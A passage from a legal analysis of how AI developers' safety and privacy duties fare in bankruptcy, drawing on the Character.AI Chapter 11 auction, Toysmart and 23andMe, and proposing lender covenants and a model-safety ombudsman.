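A free-and-clear order removes old claims, but it doesn't exempt the buyer from laws that apply to its own conduct. 28 U.S.C. § 959(b) requires a debtor to run its property according to state law, as any other owner must. Developer A would therefore still have to follow its published framework under California's SB 53 while it operated in Chapter 11, although it could amend that framework.

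In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. The trustee of a bankrupt waste-oil company had abandoned a New York site containing more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil, removed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. The Court described this as a narrow exception that does not cover speculative dangers.

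### Toysmart and the privacy ombudsman

Toysmart, an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney, had promised customers that it would never share their data. When it failed in 2000, it put its customer list up for sale. The FTC sued for deception, then agreed to a settlement that allowed the list to be sold only with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business. That buyer would have had to follow the old privacy policy and get customers' consent to any material change. Many states still objected. In 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed, which provided some money for creditors.

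Congress responded in 2005. A debtor whose privacy policy prohibits the transfer of personal data can now sell the data only in a way that is consistent with the policy, or after a review. For that review, section 332 provides for an independent consumer privacy ombudsman, who advises the judge on the risks to customers and possible alternatives. To approve the sale, the judge must consider the circumstances and find that no one has shown it would break other laws.

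The ombudsman cannot veto a sale. A promise to test models does not trigger a review, because the trigger is a promise about personal data. Section 333 comes closer to protecting safety, because it provides for an ombudsman to monitor patient care when a healthcare business goes bankrupt, but there is no equivalent for AI developers.

### Character.AI's auction

Character.AI, the chatbot company whose founders Google hired in 2024, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It also faced investigations and lawsuits over allegations that its chatbots had pushed children towards self-harm and suicide. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell or license all or substantially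 all of its assets free and clear.

Disney made the opening (stalking-horse) bid, offering $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. The licence covers training and safety code but not user data or finished models, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Disney also budgeted $180 million for Character.AI's staff, according to PPC Land, a trade site. If Disney hires them, the result will resemble the licence and hiring in Move 4, carried out with a court's approval.

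Two days after the filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they expected of any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reports that they set nine conditions. These included:

- effective age checks;
- removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- no training on users' chats beyond what users had agreed to;
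- advertising opt-outs that apply to a user's whole account.

The first two concern how the product behaves, so this case partly tests whether safety duties can follow an AI business through bankruptcy. The early results were mixed. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules, and he approved the rules on 4 November. The next day, the company filed a standard contract for bidders that contained none of the nine conditions, as Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) describes.

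At the states' urging, the court ordered an independent review of any sale involving user data, "AI-related assets and platform operations", according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). The U.S. Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, chose the data privacy expert Lucy Thompson as ombudsman. Her remit includes the AI assets, but her task is to advise on privacy, not on whether the models are safe.

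On 14 November, Character.AI chose an opening bidder for everything outside Disney's licence. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the terms of the contract, which was signed on 16 November. Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with attorneys general, but these expired at closing. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for after closing.

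The contract also required a court order that let the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", protected the buyer from claims over earlier chats, and imposed no duties the buyer had not agreed to. That last term is the opposite of a successor clause. It could not exempt the buyer from state law, but it would let the buyer refuse to close the sale if the judge added the states' conditions to the order.

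Character.AI asked to keep the buyer's financial backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer, which was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

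Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale on 23 November, in a case summarised by the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The deal included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and risk scores for users the company had flagged. The buyer did not have to follow the old privacy policy, which had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and could pass the data to an affiliate or new owner without telling anyone. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, and to attach conditions to any sale.

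They also complained that Character.AI had given bidders information about its safety failures that it had not given the court or the states. A judge deciding whether to add safety conditions needs that information at least as much as bidders need it to set a price.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction with a bid for the brand, website, apps and AI models. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026) values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won its licence at $20 million.

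In the same announcement, the company told its critics that the buyer would run the platform rather than trade in data, and that chats were moving only so that users could keep their accounts. It also said that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer, and that the buyer was "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards that Character.ai has upheld".

Excluding under-18 accounts is a real concession, and the company describes it as a term of the deal, but it may not protect every child. The states say that the company may have recorded many children as adults, and users who have since turned 18 may have chatted as minors. The exclusion also wouldn't remove anything the models had already learned from children's chats, if the company trained on them. The statement about standards is much weaker because users and regulators have no contractual right to enforce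 it, though a false statement could still expose the buyer to liability under deception law.

As of 5 December 2026, both sales still needed approval from Judge Shannon, who was due to hear them on 7 and 8 December. He is under pressure to approve a deal because the $24.7 million in cash would cover only about three months of the company's recent losses. But the states have some leverage because a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, has offered $22.5 million plus other consideration, so losing the first buyer over a reasonable condition would not necessarily end the platform.

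### 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 while holding DNA data from about 15 million customers. States opposed selling that data without customers' express consent, including in *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025). TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won the bidding at $305 million.

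The parties restructured the sale to address the states' objections. 23andMe would move the business into a new subsidiary and then sell that subsidiary to TTAM, so the company holding the data would change owners but would not hand the data to an outsider. Several states, including California, still objected, but the judge approved the sale in June. Anti-avoidance clauses try to catch two-step transfers much like this one, although here everyone could see both steps in advance.

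TTAM also accepted conditions that Character.AI's November contract lacked. It promised to follow the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data, and not pass genetic data to a later buyer unless that buyer accepted similar terms. TTAM's founder already knew the business and wanted customers to stay, so TTAM probably gave up little by making these promises. A bidder that wanted only A's weights would have less reason to make them.

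### Developer A's auction

The table shows how A's main duties would fare in Move 6.

| Source of the duty | While A is bankrupt | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Testing contract with the Evaluator | A can reject it | The buyer owes nothing unless it agrees |
| California's SB 53 | A must still follow its framework | The buyer has duties only if it is a frontier developer itself, and under its own framework |
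| Law that binds anyone who holds the weights | A must comply | The buyer must comply |
| Licence from an independent Holder | A may need the Holder's consent to keep it | The buyer needs its own licence |

The Evaluator's best opportunity is before the auction. Bidding rules usually require a deposit and proof of funds, and they can also require a safety plan. Character.AI's notice, like most, allowed for "higher or otherwise better" offers, so the highest price does not have to win. Suppose one bidder offers A $5 billion without agreeing to testing, and another offers $4.9 billion and will sign the Evaluator's contract. If A takes the lower bid, ordinary creditors receive 8.75 cents on the dollar instead of 10. A could justify that if the signed contract reduced the risk of lawsuits or regulatory delay, but creditors would have good grounds to object if the gap were $1 billion.

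The Evaluator should also make sure it receives formal notice of the sale. In a 2016 case over General Motors' faulty ignition switches, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a free-and-clear order against car owners who had not received proper notice and had lost the chance to argue for better terms.

### Weights with dangerous capabilities

A model can be copied, unlike a factory, so losing bidders could leave with a copy if A lets them inspect the weights before bidding. A should instead let bidders test the model on A's own computers, keep security staff on the payroll until the sale closes, and verify afterwards that only the buyer has a copy.

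Anyone with enough money may bid unless another law prevents it. The United States can review a foreign buyer on national-security grounds even in bankruptcy. After the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese group Wanxiang bought most of the company for about $257 million, and an American firm bought its military business. A court could similarly separate a dangerous model from A's ordinary products. But the review mainly concerns foreign control, so it would not stop a careless American buyer.

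Secured lenders may acquire the weights without paying any new money, because Section 363(k) normally lets them bid the debt the company owes them (a "credit bid"). In the bankruptcy of Stream TV, a display technology company, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania described a settlement that let a creditor group's company bid $150 million of a $180 million secured claim. A bank that took A's weights this way would have no safety team and would probably want to resell them quickly.

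Deletion would be the safest outcome for some models, but A's managers could not simply delete an asset worth billions to creditors. A government, or a fund set up by other developers, could pay for deletion, as Disney's subsidiary did with Toysmart's list, but it would have to outbid everyone who wanted to use the model. An agency can also order deletion if it has legal grounds. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete models built from users' photos, after alleging that the app had deceived those users. A dangerous capability alone does not give the FTC the same grounds.

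An old model might attract no bidders and still be dangerous. If A could no longer pay to guard it, *Midlantic* might prevent A from abandoning the weights on poorly protected servers, but only if a state law specifically addressed that hazard. A general duty to describe security practices is probably not enough.

Escrow, in which a neutral party holds a copy of the weights, gives limited protection. If A still owns the weights, they belong to the estate wherever the copy is, and the court can order the escrow agent to hand it over. Transferring ownership to a Holder gives stronger protection, but a court can undo a transfer made within two years before the bankruptcy filing, and often longer under state law, if A was insolvent and received too little in return. A should therefore transfer its weights while it is financially healthy and get a valuable licence in exchange. Choosing a charity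 as the Holder adds protection because, if the charity itself goes bankrupt, the Code requires it to follow the ordinary state rules on transferring charitable property, so an attorney general can still object.

### Binding the lenders

A bankrupt developer can reject its own promises, but not promises its lenders have made to others. Those lenders also have a lot of influence, because a free-and-clear sale often needs their consent and they may finance the company during the case. The Evaluator could therefore ask each secured lender to sign the following terms when it makes the loan.

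> 1. The Lender will not take the weights of a Covered Model, or bid its debt for them, unless it has first promised the Evaluator to perform A's testing contract for that model.
> 2. The Lender will not consent to a sale of those weights unless the buyer has made the same promise.
> 3. If the Lender finances A during a bankruptcy, it will require A to keep the weights secure and not to give any bidder a copy before closing.
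> 4. If no buyer has signed within 90 days of the bankruptcy filing, the Evaluator may name someone to buy the weights for deletion at the price of the best remaining bid. If nobody does so within 30 days, Clause 2 lapses.
> 5. The Lender will transfer its loan only to someone who accepts these terms.

In Move 6, these terms give bidders a reason to sign even if A's contract does not survive. They also give creditors some protection, because the restriction on sales lapses after four months. Clause 4 binds only the Lender, so the judge would still have to approve any sale for deletion.

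Even with these terms, a judge can approve a sale without the Lender's consent in some cases, for example if the price exceeds the total of all the liens on the weights. A court might also decline to enforce terms that interfered too much with the auction. Lenders would charge more for a loan with these restrictions, and a developer already short of cash might find no lender willing to accept them.

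### What regulators could add

Attorneys general can already appear in a bankruptcy and argue that a sale would break the law, as 42 of them did against Character.AI. But few laws restrict the transfer of a frontier model, which makes that argument difficult. If the transfer required a regulator's consent, as it does for a nuclear licence, bankruptcy would not normally remove that requirement.

Congress could create a model-safety ombudsman like the ombudsmen in sections 332 and 333. The ombudsman would see the developer's confidential test results, advise the judge on each bidder and propose conditions. This would cost little and fit existing procedure, but the judge could still choose the highest bid.

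A state can't change bankruptcy law, but it can regulate anyone who holds a dangerous model within its borders. A statute could require every holder to secure the model's weights and test each version before release. Under the reasoning in *Kovacs*, the winning bidder would then owe those duties because it held the weights, even if the sale order freed it from every promise A had made.
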